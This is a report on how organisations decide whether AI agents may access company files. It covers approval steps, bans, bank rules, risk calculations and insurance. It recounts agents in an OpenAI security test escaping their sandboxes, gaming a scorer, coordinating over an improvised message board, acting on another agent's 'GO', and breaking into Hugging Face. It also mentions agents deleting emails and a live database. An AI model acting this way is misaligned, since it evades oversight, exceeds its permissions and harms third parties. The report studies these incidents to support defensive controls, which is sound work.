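| OCC framework, November 2026 | Nobody (a resource for OCC examiners) | No fixed requirement, though examiners may consider permissions, data sensitivity and reversibility | Which controls belong to each risk tier |
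| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | No broad or unrestricted access, and only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | What counts as low-risk or non-sensitive, and when an organisation may go further |

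## How organisations decide whether to grant access

Laws such as HIPAA and DORA require an organisation to assess the risk before it connects an agent to its files, but they leave the decision to the organisation. OpenAI ends its guide for security managers with a checklist for deciding which agents are ready for real work. The table puts the checklist's main steps in order, adds a step for classifying the files, and applies them to an insurer that wants an agent to check whether new claims have all the documents they need. OpenAI doesn't specify who may refuse access, so the last two columns show one workable arrangement.

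| Step | Who can refuse | A good reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the task and its owner | Head of claims | Ordinary software could do the job, or nobody will answer for the results |
| 2. Classify the files | Data-protection officer | The folder holds medical reports that the task doesn't need |
| 3. List what the agent can reach | Security team, or the legal team for the supplier's terms | The list is incomplete, or the supplier keeps data for too long |
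| 4. Remove what it doesn't need | Manager of the document store | The store can't limit the agent to the right folder |
| 5. Test | Security testers | A planted instruction gets claims data out |
| 6. Run a pilot | Head of claims | Checking the agent's work takes longer than doing it by hand |
| 7. Set conditions for wider access, and apply them | Chief risk officer | The pilot missed a condition |

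The head of claims benefits from any time saved, so someone else should also be able to refuse access. A refusal is more useful if it states what would reverse it. OpenAI similarly says that when a task is blocked, staff should know which limit stopped the agent and what evidence would justify an exception.

### The task, its owner and the files

A request for an agent to "help the claims team" is too vague to approve because it sets no limit on which files the agent needs. If the task is instead to "list the missing documents in each claim received this week", the agent needs this week's claims and a list of required documents, and has no reason to open the payment system.

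OpenAI recommends an inventory that covers pilots as well as established agents. For each agent, the inventory should record the accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. The owner needs the authority to stop the agent and enough time to deal with its mistakes.

Many organisations already sort their data into classes. *Using AI Tools with University Data*, from Southern Methodist University in Texas, matches the university's three classes (public, private and restricted) to the AI tools it has approved for each. Staff must find out a file's class before using the file with a tool.

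Deciding access by each document's class works well with a chatbot, because the employee picks each document, but with an agent the employee usually picks a folder and the agent picks the documents. An insurer should therefore give each folder the class of its most sensitive file. If one claim in a folder of 400 includes a psychiatric report, the insurer can either treat the whole folder as medical data or move the report elsewhere.

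### What the agent can reach, and what to remove

The list of what an agent can reach should include connected folders, connectors, browsers, helper programs and any passwords in readable files. OpenAI advises reviewing these in combination as well as one by one. Suppose the security team approves access to the claims folder on Monday and an email connector on Thursday. Each approval may look reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send claims to a stranger.

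The list should also include the model's provider. In June 2026 Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model because of Anthropic's new data-retention policies (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*). Microsoft was concerned that sensitive information could be exposed in Anthropic's systems. Tighter folder limits would reduce the data a provider receives, but not how long the provider keeps it. The insurer's legal team can therefore have good grounds to refuse even when its security team is satisfied.

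The insurer then removes any access the task doesn't need. To check for missing documents, the agent only needs to read the weekly folder and write a list somewhere else, so it can do without web access, email and a command shell. If the document store can't restrict the agent to that folder, an employee could give it a copy of the week's claims instead. The security team should then try to open a forbidden file with the agent's own login, because settings that look right may still allow access.

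### Testing and the pilot

OpenAI recommends tests that hide harmful instructions inside otherwise useful material. The insurer could plant a sentence in an invented claim form that tells the agent to copy other customers' bank details into its list. If the agent ignores the sentence, the testers still don't know whether the barriers around the model work, so they should make the forbidden request directly through the agent's tools and confirm that the document store refuses it. They should also check that staff can stop the agent and cancel its access.

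A pilot shows how the agent performs in ordinary work. The US-based Axos Bank began with a pilot that was too large and had no specific goal. Kevin Hearn, who heads development for its consumer bank, gave 300 employees access to an AI agent and got 300 different results, according to *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward* (Shittu, 2026). Some employees used it to write code and some to fix code, while others struggled to give it useful instructions, so the quality of the code varied.

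Hearn cut the group to about five to seven people. They refine an agent for one area with the staff who will use it, then pass it on. Shittu attributes the cut to inconsistent results and mentions no leak or deletion, although Axos is sometimes cited as a bank that retreated from agents on safety grounds. The case is better evidence for choosing a task before choosing the users. Hearn credits the small team with keeping unsuitable information away from the agents, and says the agents have no access to the outside world.

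A handful of specialists can improve an agent, but they can't show how a hurried claims handler will use it. The insurer could follow their work with a trial of 20 ordinary handlers, in which ten use the agent, ten work without it, and the groups swap after a month. The insurer should time the whole job, including checking the agent's work.

If staff check 300 of the agent's results in a pilot and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For an insurer with 20,000 claims a year, that would mean 200 claims with serious errors.

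### Conditions for wider access

The insurer should write down its conditions for wider access before the pilot starts. Otherwise, people who have come to like the agent may find reasons to excuse its failures. The conditions might be:

- the agent opened no file outside the weekly folder
- staff found no serious errors in 300 checked claims
- the IT department restored the whole folder within four hours in a drill
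- the log accounted for every action in a random sample of 50

OpenAI calls this stage an "expansion gate". Before expanding an agent's reach, the organisation documents how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It also confirms that monitoring and recovery can support the change. The insurer would do well to add staff, files or actions one at a time. If it adds all three at once and errors rise, it won't know which change caused them.

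Approval also needs an end date, because suppliers change their products. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic turned on its Chrome extension by default for Enterprise customers that had not already disabled it, according to Harmonic Security, which sells AI security software. It did the same with the browser inside the Claude app, without notifying users. Harmonic also warns that a staff role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains each new feature that Anthropic releases. If an insurer approved an agent without a browser in August, its staff could therefore have had one in September without anyone at the insurer approving it. OpenAI recommends keeping new actions unavailable until the responsible person has reviewed them.

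### Bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a free, open-source agent that can read information on a computer and operate its mouse and keyboard. According to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, it needs unusually broad access to private data. In one well-known failure, reported in Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, it began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta.

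The University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw and similar personal agents on its centrally managed devices from 7 May 2026. It cited ethics, information security, data protection and risk management, and said the risks come from how the application is built and operates. Because the university objects to the product's basic design, a new setting is unlikely to change its decision.

Kakao, a South Korean internet company, restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices in February, and its competitor Naver and the marketplace Danggeun also restricted it, according to Financial News (2026). In *Beware of agentic AI security risks*, the Chinese University of Hong Kong told users not to install OpenClaw on any machine connected to the campus network and not to process personal data with it.

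Each boundary leaves a gap. A ban that covers only managed devices doesn't apply to an employee's own laptop, and one that covers only the organisation's network stops applying when the employee goes home. A rule about personal data applies everywhere, but the organisation can't technically enforce it on machines it doesn't control.

The Straits Times, relying on unnamed sources, reports that in March Chinese authorities barred some employees of state banks and agencies from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used their employer's network. Some notices required only prior approval. Several organisations also told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. A ban without this step may leave the software running on machines where people installed it earlier.

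### Read-only access at Citi and Schwab

Some of the clearest published rules on read-only access concern customers' bank accounts, not company files, and the agents come from outside the bank. A customer gives a personal assistant such as Meta's Muse a bank password and asks it to manage household money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer, so the agent gets all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. An agent that uses an employee's login causes the same problem inside a company.

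In October 2026 several large US banks set out or tightened their rules:

| Bank | Login with the customer's password | Read-only access | Moving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Prohibited | Limited, through certain approved data-sharing providers | Prohibited |
| Schwab | Blocked for unauthorised agents | Planned connections for balances and research | Prohibited |
| JPMorgan | Prohibited | Through data-sharing providers such as Plaid | Prohibited |
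| Wells Fargo | At the customer's own risk, under terms effective from 24 November | Through data-sharing providers | At the customer's own risk |

Citi relies on intermediaries that already pass account data to budgeting apps. Schwab is building its own connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to limit access through the permissions it applies, as a company would for its document store.

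Wells Fargo's terms treat the customer as having authorised every transaction an agent starts, which changes who pays if one goes wrong but not what the agent can access. JPMorgan blocks outside agents, and from January 2027 its agreement will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

The banks also have a commercial reason to stop agents from moving money. An agent could automatically shift savings from current accounts that pay about 0.1% to products that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review quotes one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The evidence of harm so far is much weaker. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, and that Schwab's chief executive said his firm does not block a high number of agents.

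Read-only access to company files is better suited to tasks that produce a separate list, such as the insurer's document check, than to tasks that change the files, such as correcting totals.

### Chosen folders at Syracuse University

In February 2026 Syracuse University switched off Cowork for everyone in its Claude Enterprise account. The university's *Claude Cowork* gives six reasons. Cowork's activity did not appear in the audit logs or the Compliance API, and conversations stayed on users' computers, outside the university's retention rules. Syracuse also feared that users would connect folders with student records, that planted text would hijack the agent, and that the product, still in preview, would change. Finally, the university could not switch Cowork on for only some users.

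Syracuse has since reversed the decision. Students, faculty and staff can now request Cowork and Claude Code after watching a training video, according to the university's undated announcement, *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available*. The announcement gives no reason, but at least two of the objections had weakened by September. The Compliance API had begun to cover Cowork, and Harmonic Security describes custom roles that let Enterprise customers restrict Cowork to chosen groups.

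Syracuse University appears to have accepted the remaining risks from local storage, planted text and badly chosen folders, subject to conditions. *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* tells users to sign in with their university address, check the results before using them, and keep the browser agent away from systems full of student records or personnel files. The browser agent works only on sites that users have approved and needs their permission before it does anything irreversible.

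Under this arrangement, the user chooses the folder, so safe use depends heavily on the training video. A bank could leave less to its staff by using a setting Harmonic recommends for managed computers, which limits the folders employees can connect. The bank could permit one working folder per team and exclude everything else.

The February refusal was still useful because Syracuse had listed specific faults and could later check whether Anthropic had fixed them.

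### Wide access at Naver

According to Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, Naver has deployed the tool across its entire engineering organisation, and thousands of its engineers use it. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement which files the tool can open or which actions need approval. Giving the tool to many engineers doesn't necessarily give it access to personnel files or customers' messages.

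Naver was also among the companies that restricted OpenClaw. It could judge each product and task separately instead of banning or allowing all agents. An insurer could likewise give all its programmers a coding agent, limit claims handlers' agents to one folder and refuse agents any access to its fraud investigations.

### A worked example of the expected gain

Suppose the insurer's pilot has gone well and the insurer is deciding whether to give the agent to all 200 claims staff. The figures below are invented. The agent saves each person two hours a week for 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time costs $60. Controls cost $300,000 a year. Each year, the agent adds a 1% chance of a leak that costs $8 million and a 5% chance of a deletion that costs $500,000.

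*expected net gain = value of time saved − cost of controls − (chance of a leak × its cost) − (chance of a deletion × its cost)*

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 200 × 2 × 46 × $60 | $1,104,000 |
| Controls | Fixed cost | −$300,000 |
| Expected cost of leaks | 1% × $8,000,000 | −$80,000 |
| Expected cost of deletions | 5% × $500,000 | −$25,000 |
| **Expected net gain** | | **$699,000** |

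The result looks comfortable, but it is only as reliable as its inputs, and the insurer can't measure all of them well.

| Input | How well the insurer can measure it |
|---|---|
| Hours saved | Fairly well, if it times the same work with and without the agent and includes checking |
| Value of an hour | Partly. Wages are known, but the gain is real only if staff use the time for something useful |
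| Cost of controls | Well, after the first year |
| Chance of a leak | Poorly |
| Cost of a leak | Poorly, because it depends on which files leave and who gets them |
| Chance of a deletion | Partly, from mistakes and near misses in the pilot |
| Cost of a deletion | Fairly well, from a timed recovery drill |

The insurer needs to know how many hours its claims handlers save, and published productivity figures don't measure that. For example, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), in *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward*, a post from Google Cloud's security office, cite a study in which programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks a week.

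The chance of a leak is the hardest input to check. If the other figures stay the same, the agent stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches about 9.7% a year. But even at 9.7%, the insurer would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a leak in its first year, so a year without one would be little evidence that the real figure was 1%.

Errors in two inputs can also add up. If the agent saves one hour a week instead of two and the chance of a leak is 3% instead of 1%, the expected gain of $699,000 becomes a loss of $13,000. Both changes are plausible, because staff who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves, and the 1% figure is only a guess.

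The insurer should include only the risk that the agent adds. If employees already cause a leak in 2% of years and the agent would raise that to 3%, the insurer should use 1%. This makes the estimate even harder, because the insurer has to know both rates.

The same method is more useful for comparing two versions of the agent. Suppose limiting the agent to open claims would reduce the cost of a leak from $8 million to $1 million. If the annual chance of a leak is 1%, the limit is worth $70,000 a year. That equals less than eight minutes a week of each employee's time, so by this measure the limit is worthwhile only if it takes up less time than that. If the chance were 5%, the limit would be worth nearly 40 minutes a week per employee.

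The insurer also needs to decide how large a loss it can bear in a single year, because an average doesn't show how bad one year could be. In a year with a leak, it would lose about $7.2 million even if nothing else went wrong.

### Whether bans push staff to unapproved tools

A ban may reduce the risk less than calculated if staff respond by using agents the company can't see. Chuvakin and Kaganovich argue that blocking agents doesn't work, because people use whatever gets the job done fastest. An employee who can't get an approved agent may connect a consumer one to the work mailbox.

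Their evidence that bans lead to unapproved use is thin. They assert that earlier bans on generative AI often did so, but give no figures. For agents, they only "presume" that blocking will fail, and they acknowledged in September 2025 that the threat had "yet to materialize". They illustrate the harm unapproved use might do with three invented incidents. None starts with a ban, so the incidents don't show that bans cause unapproved use. In one, the analyst who builds an unapproved agent works for a firm that encourages experiments.

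Some evidence from 2026 suggests that people use agents despite warnings or without permission. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite widespread warnings, but doesn't show whether it grew inside the companies that blocked it. Bank customers are a closer parallel to employees at those companies. IBTimes UK reports that many customers gave agents their login details without the bank's approval, evidently for convenience. Unlike these customers, though, an employee who hands over a password risks losing their job.

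Many of those who argue against bans sell agents or tools to secure them. Google Cloud sells both, and OpenAI, which also warns that strict controls can push people towards less supervised tools, sells agents. Palazzolo reports that Nvidia and several startups are racing to offer businesses safer versions of OpenClaw. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company that hears it from a supplier should ask how many employees used unapproved agents before and after a ban, and how the supplier counted them.

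A ban can arguably work if the company enforces it and gives staff another way to do the job. Naver blocked OpenClaw, but its engineers have Claude Code. Its comics business, Naver Webtoon, made the paid version of Google's Gemini its official AI tool in 2025 and requires a security review before employees use it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Control Begins at the AI Input Stage*. When Syracuse refused Cowork, it directed people to Claude's chat product and Claude Code. These cases show that organisations can combine a ban with an alternative, but they don't show how many people still use the banned tool.

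Enforcement also has to cover personal accounts, because an employee could otherwise switch from the company's Claude account to a private one on the same laptop and bypass all the company's settings. Harmonic Security describes a feature called tenant restrictions that prevents this. The company's network adds the company's account number to each request to Anthropic, which then refuses requests from any other account.

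This feature works only if the company can decrypt its employees' web traffic, and customers on the Team plan can't use it. Anthropic's documentation doesn't list the mobile apps or the Chrome extension as covered. The feature controls only Claude, so the company needs separate blocks for other agents. The feature also can't stop a claims handler from photographing a document and uploading it from a phone.

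A ban can still reduce the largest losses even if some people evade it. An employee who installs an unapproved agent on a work laptop may expose every file that their login can open, whereas copying one claim into a private chatbot exposes one customer. Blocking the installation prevents the larger leak, although employees can still copy claims into chatbots.

The insurer can partly check whether its own policy works. Suppose its network blocks 400 requests a week to unapproved agents, and the number falls to 50 after staff get an approved one. That would suggest that most people wanted an agent but didn't mind which one. The network can't detect agent use on personal phones, so the insurer should also run an anonymous survey. Harmonic advises companies that announce a ban to explain how staff can request an agent. A claims handler who gets an answer within a week has less reason to look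 for a way around the ban than one who waits six months.

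## How the risk of large-scale disruption changes the decision

The insurer's calculation included a leak and a deletion but not a failure that stops all claims handling. Large-scale disruption is damage or downtime that stops one of an organisation's core services or spreads beyond the organisation. It is probably much rarer than a deleted folder, but one case could cost more than the organisation can pay.

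### How a local fault becomes a large one

Suppose each of the insurer's 200 claims handlers has 25 open claims and an agent that is allowed to update and close them. On a Friday evening the provider changes the model, and the new version misreads the dates on one form. The agents start closing valid claims as late. If one agent did this while its handler watched, the handler might lose a few minutes reopening claims. Five features of the set-up could make the same fault far more harmful.

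| Feature | What it adds to the fault |
|---|---|
| Shared credentials | One service account can close claims in every office, and revoking its key stops all 200 agents |
| Links between systems | The claims system cancels payments and sends rejection letters, which restoring the files won't undo |
| Unattended work | The agents run for about 60 hours before anyone looks on Monday morning |
| Many agents on one model | All 200 misread the form in the same way, so they close 5,000 claims instead of 25 |
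| A core process that depends on agents | The insurer has moved staff to other work, so switching off the agents also stops claims handling |

Dependence on agents also makes people slower to stop them. A manager will stop the agents on a suspicion if staff can return to manual work, but may otherwise wait for proof while the damage grows.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and one another.

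To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI ran them without several safeguards that its customers' products have. OpenAI says these included the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer. Most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for less of it.

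Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They turned a shared internal service that supplied their software packages into a message board and a route to the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

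OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

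Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They went from control of one process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. On 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

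A week earlier, on 4 July, OpenAI had an outage of its own when the shared package service became unavailable. The agents had already gained unauthorised control of the service, but OpenAI attributed the outage to the volume of their activity.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed the improvised messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the July outage, security staff closed some of the routes the agents had used, but the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

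Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not assess how far the break-in went or how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so the figures for the harm come from the two companies involved.

### What carries over to an office agent

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", and office agents differ from the test agents in important ways. Nobody asks an office agent to exploit software. It normally runs a released model, with the product's safeguards on and much less computing time per task.

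OpenAI later found, in tests with the same kind of task, that agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions of a commercial product. OpenAI describes its results with the Codex harness as preliminary, and it was testing its own products. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a problem for a large organisation. If half of the insurer's 200 agents misbehaved without these safeguards, about one would still do so with them.

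OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Offices have milder versions of all three. A file may be missing, an agent may run overnight, and one agent may pass work to another.

An episode from May resembles office work more closely than the attack does. During training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete using files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It kept trying and eventually made an unsuccessful attempt to break out through the package service. An employee could easily create a similar problem by forgetting to share a folder. Because the agent was still in training, the episode doesn't show how often a commercial agent would react this way.

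The lesson about credentials carries over most directly. OpenAI had given many test agents the same login to the package service, and the agents got into Hugging Face partly by using user credentials left exposed on the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of the later spread to exposed service credentials. It recommends familiar remedies, including least privilege and short-lived credentials, which also protect against human attackers.

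Agents can also act on permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. In one test, an agent at first did not run code at Hugging Face because it had no permission, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. If a bank's agents pass work to each other, the payment system should check which employee authorised a payment and never accept a message from another agent as approval.

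### How US banks responded

Some US banks began to restrict their own agents more tightly after the incident, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). The story, which Hindustan Times carries in full, relies mostly on unnamed banking and industry sources, and the number of sources for each control varies considerably.

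| What banks are doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Narrowing agents' access, for instance by keeping them off critical systems, and getting better at detecting and halting harmful behaviour | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, and reviewing kill switches | Four |
| Giving agents fewer credentials, activities and systems, and isolating test environments from daily operations | Two |
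| Separating agents more firmly from other technology, and managing their access through existing identity programmes | Two |
| Limiting how long agents work, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and planning how to operate after a shutdown | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

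Readers can't tell whether "one of the sources" is the same person each time, or how many banks use each control. "Reviewing" a kill switch is also weaker than having a working one. The evidence for separation from critical systems is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for caps on running time and workload is weak.

Three sources said that some of these access controls existed before the incident and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed. The sources also said that no bank had so far been caught up in such an incident, so the banks were taking precautions after an incident in another industry.

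Reuters reports that all the major US banks use agents, in areas including payments and wealth management. One source said the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models, but the banks seem to have kept their agents and reduced what each can access.

The controls supported by only one source still make sense given what happened at OpenAI. A workload cap would limit the kind of traffic that overwhelmed the package service. A backup process for loans lets a bank switch off a suspect agent without turning borrowers away, so it is easier to decide on an early shutdown.

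### A rare loss that the firm cannot bear

The insurer expected to gain $699,000 a year from giving agents to its 200 claims staff. Suppose it now includes in that estimate the risk of a disruption that would cost $40 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Like the earlier figures, these are invented.

*expected cost of disruption = 0.1% × $40,000,000 = $40,000 a year*

The expected gain falls to $659,000, which still looks comfortable. The agents stop being worthwhile only when the chance of disruption reaches the break-even point:

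*$699,000 ÷ $40,000,000 = about 1.7% a year*

The insurer can't tell from experience whether its yearly risk of a disruption is above or below 1.7%, because even at 1.7% it would have about an 84% chance of going ten years without one.

The average is also a good guide only if the firm survives to collect its gains. One disruption would cost $40 million, about 57 years of expected gains at $699,000 a year. If losing more than $10 million would leave the insurer unable to pay its customers' claims, a disruption in the second year would end the business before it could collect later gains. The insurer therefore has good reason to refuse access, even though the expected gain is positive.

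The organisation could also reduce the agents' maximum completed effect, which is the most harm they can do before a person or another system must decide whether they continue. Suppose the claims system accepts 1,000 closures from agents and then blocks more until an employee has reviewed a sample. The agents could then wrongly close at most a fifth of the 5,000 open claims. If the cost falls in proportion, the worst disruption would cost $8 million.

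| Choice | Expected yearly gain | Largest loss from one disruption | Within the $10 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agents full access | $659,000 | $40 million | No |
| Cap closures at 1,000 | $691,000, less the cost of the cap | $8 million | Yes |
| Refuse | $0 | None from agents | Yes |

Without the cap, the insurer would have to refuse the agents. Compared with refusing, the cap is worth up to $691,000 a year, which would pay for many hours of employees' time to review samples. A manager who looked only at averages would spend no more than $32,000 a year on the cap, because that is how much it reduces the expected cost of disruption.

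The claims system has to enforce the cap, because an agent that misreads a form may also miscount its closures. The cap must also apply to all the agents together, because a limit of 25 closures per agent would still allow 5,000 in total.

The insurer should also add up the losses that could come from a single event. A planted document that made agents close claims might also make them send out customers' data. An $8 million leak and an $8 million disruption would together exceed the limit, though either alone would be acceptable.

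### When 200 agents fail for one reason

In a common-cause failure, many agents fail at once for the same reason, such as a model update or a malicious document. Such failures can make the worst year far worse even if the expected loss stays the same.

If each of 200 agents has a 0.1% chance in a given year of making a smaller mistake that costs $20,000, the expected annual loss is 200 × 0.1% × $20,000, or $4,000, whether the agents fail separately or together.

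| | Agents fail separately | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Chance of any loss in a year | About 18% | 0.1% |
| Usual loss when something goes wrong | $20,000 | $4 million |

The insurer has about a 0.1% chance of losing more than $40,000 in a year if the agents fail separately, and the same chance of losing $4 million if they fail together. Separate failures also give more warning, because the insurer would see one about every five years and could learn from it. If the failures have a common cause, the insurer might get no warning before the $4 million loss.

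The insurer could bear a $4 million loss. With 500 agents, the same mistake would cost $10 million and reach the insurer's limit, even though no individual agent had become more dangerous. An organisation that approves agents one department at a time can exceed its limit without anyone deciding to, so somebody has to keep track of how many agents share a model, a service account or a source of documents.

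The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that agents of the same kind go wrong together. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. But these agents were reading one another's messages, so the figure reflects both their similarity and their influence on each other. Office agents that cannot exchange messages would not influence each other in this way.

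Updates are the easiest common cause to control. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), an officer of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, advises companies to reassess their controls whenever they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or widen an agent's mandate. The insurer could also give each new version to ten agents for a week before the others get it. If the insurer noticed the mistake in that week, it would cost $200,000 instead of $4 million. This works only if the provider lets customers delay an update.

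Running half the agents on a second company's model would halve the loss from a faulty update, to $2 million. It would help less against a malicious document, which might work on both models, and it wouldn't help at all if every agent used the same compromised service account. The insurer would also have two products to test.

### Whether insurance covers the loss

A firm that can bear $10 million of a $40 million loss could try to insure the other $30 million. If the loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the average payout would be $30,000 a year. Even if the insurance cost ten times that, the firm would still expect to gain about $389,000 a year from its agents. But it would be difficult to find a policy that pays out for such a loss.

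Cyber insurance may not cover damage caused by an agent, because policies are often written with intruders in mind. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that cover often depends on defined terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", while an agent may start with valid credentials and permission to be in the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* calls this the "PocketOS problem", after the company whose coding agent deleted its live database.

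The victim of someone else's agent is more likely to be insured than the company that runs the agent. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a UK law firm, expects typical cyber policies to cover the victim for unauthorised access, whether a person or software is responsible, and finds that AI exclusions that would prevent this are not yet widespread. The cyber policy of the company that runs the agent won't automatically cover attacks on others. The policy must include "system failure", and the facts must fit its definition. A policy for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself.

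So an ordinary cyber policy may well cover a loss like Hugging Face's, while the insurer whose own agents wrongly closed 5,000 claims might receive no payout.

Some insurers exclude AI losses explicitly. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use them. For a claims department that has stopped working, the wording of the cyber policy matters more than these exclusions.

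Other policies cover AI claims, but only up to a small share of their total limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. At the same ratio, a $30 million policy would pay $3 million of a $40 million loss, and the firm would have to pay the other $37 million.

Common-cause failures are also a problem for insurers. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* points out that when many companies share a model, one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A buyer with such an exclusion would have no cover if a faulty model update stopped its agents and those of many other companies on the same day.

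The market for specialist AI insurance is growing. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, so $30 million of cover may be available. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the US insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized businesses a policy from January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. That wording describes the danger much better than "unauthorized access" does.

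Prices are hard to judge because insurers have little history to work from. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, proposes a federal incident database to record how often AI losses happen and how large they are. Insurers are also still changing their terms. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley in its account of the policy reviews that followed the summer's incidents.

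It isn't always clear which policy applies, either. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider, and said each would involve different policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that they didn't say which. A firm should therefore describe its own worst case to its insurer in writing, stating that the agent will have valid credentials, and ask whether the policy would pay and how much. Until it has a clear answer, it should decide as if it had no cover.

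### Whether such events are too rare to govern access

A claims manager could fairly object that this reasoning gives too much weight to an event that has never happened in an office like hers. The Hugging Face attack came from a security test with the safeguards off. The incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal, and none of them hit a bank. Organisations also accept the risk of rare disasters from other technology. Few people think funds should avoid the cloud, even though a fund that stores everything with one cloud company could lose it all at once, as an Australian fund nearly did in 2024.

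The objection is right that nobody has shown that office agents cause large disruptions at any measurable rate, and the 0.1% in the calculation is a guess. It is also right that refusing agents may not remove the exposure. If losing the claims database would cost the insurer $40 million however it happened, the insurer was already above its limit before it considered agents, and it needs a backup process whether or not it uses them.

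The case for a limit holds even if disruptions are rare, because it depends on the size of the loss and on what the firm can survive. The firm can estimate both much better than it can estimate the chance of a disruption. A single agent doing a routine job can cause one, as at PocketOS, where car-rental firms were left without their bookings on a Saturday morning. A few months without a similar case at a bank are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several hundred years of operation.

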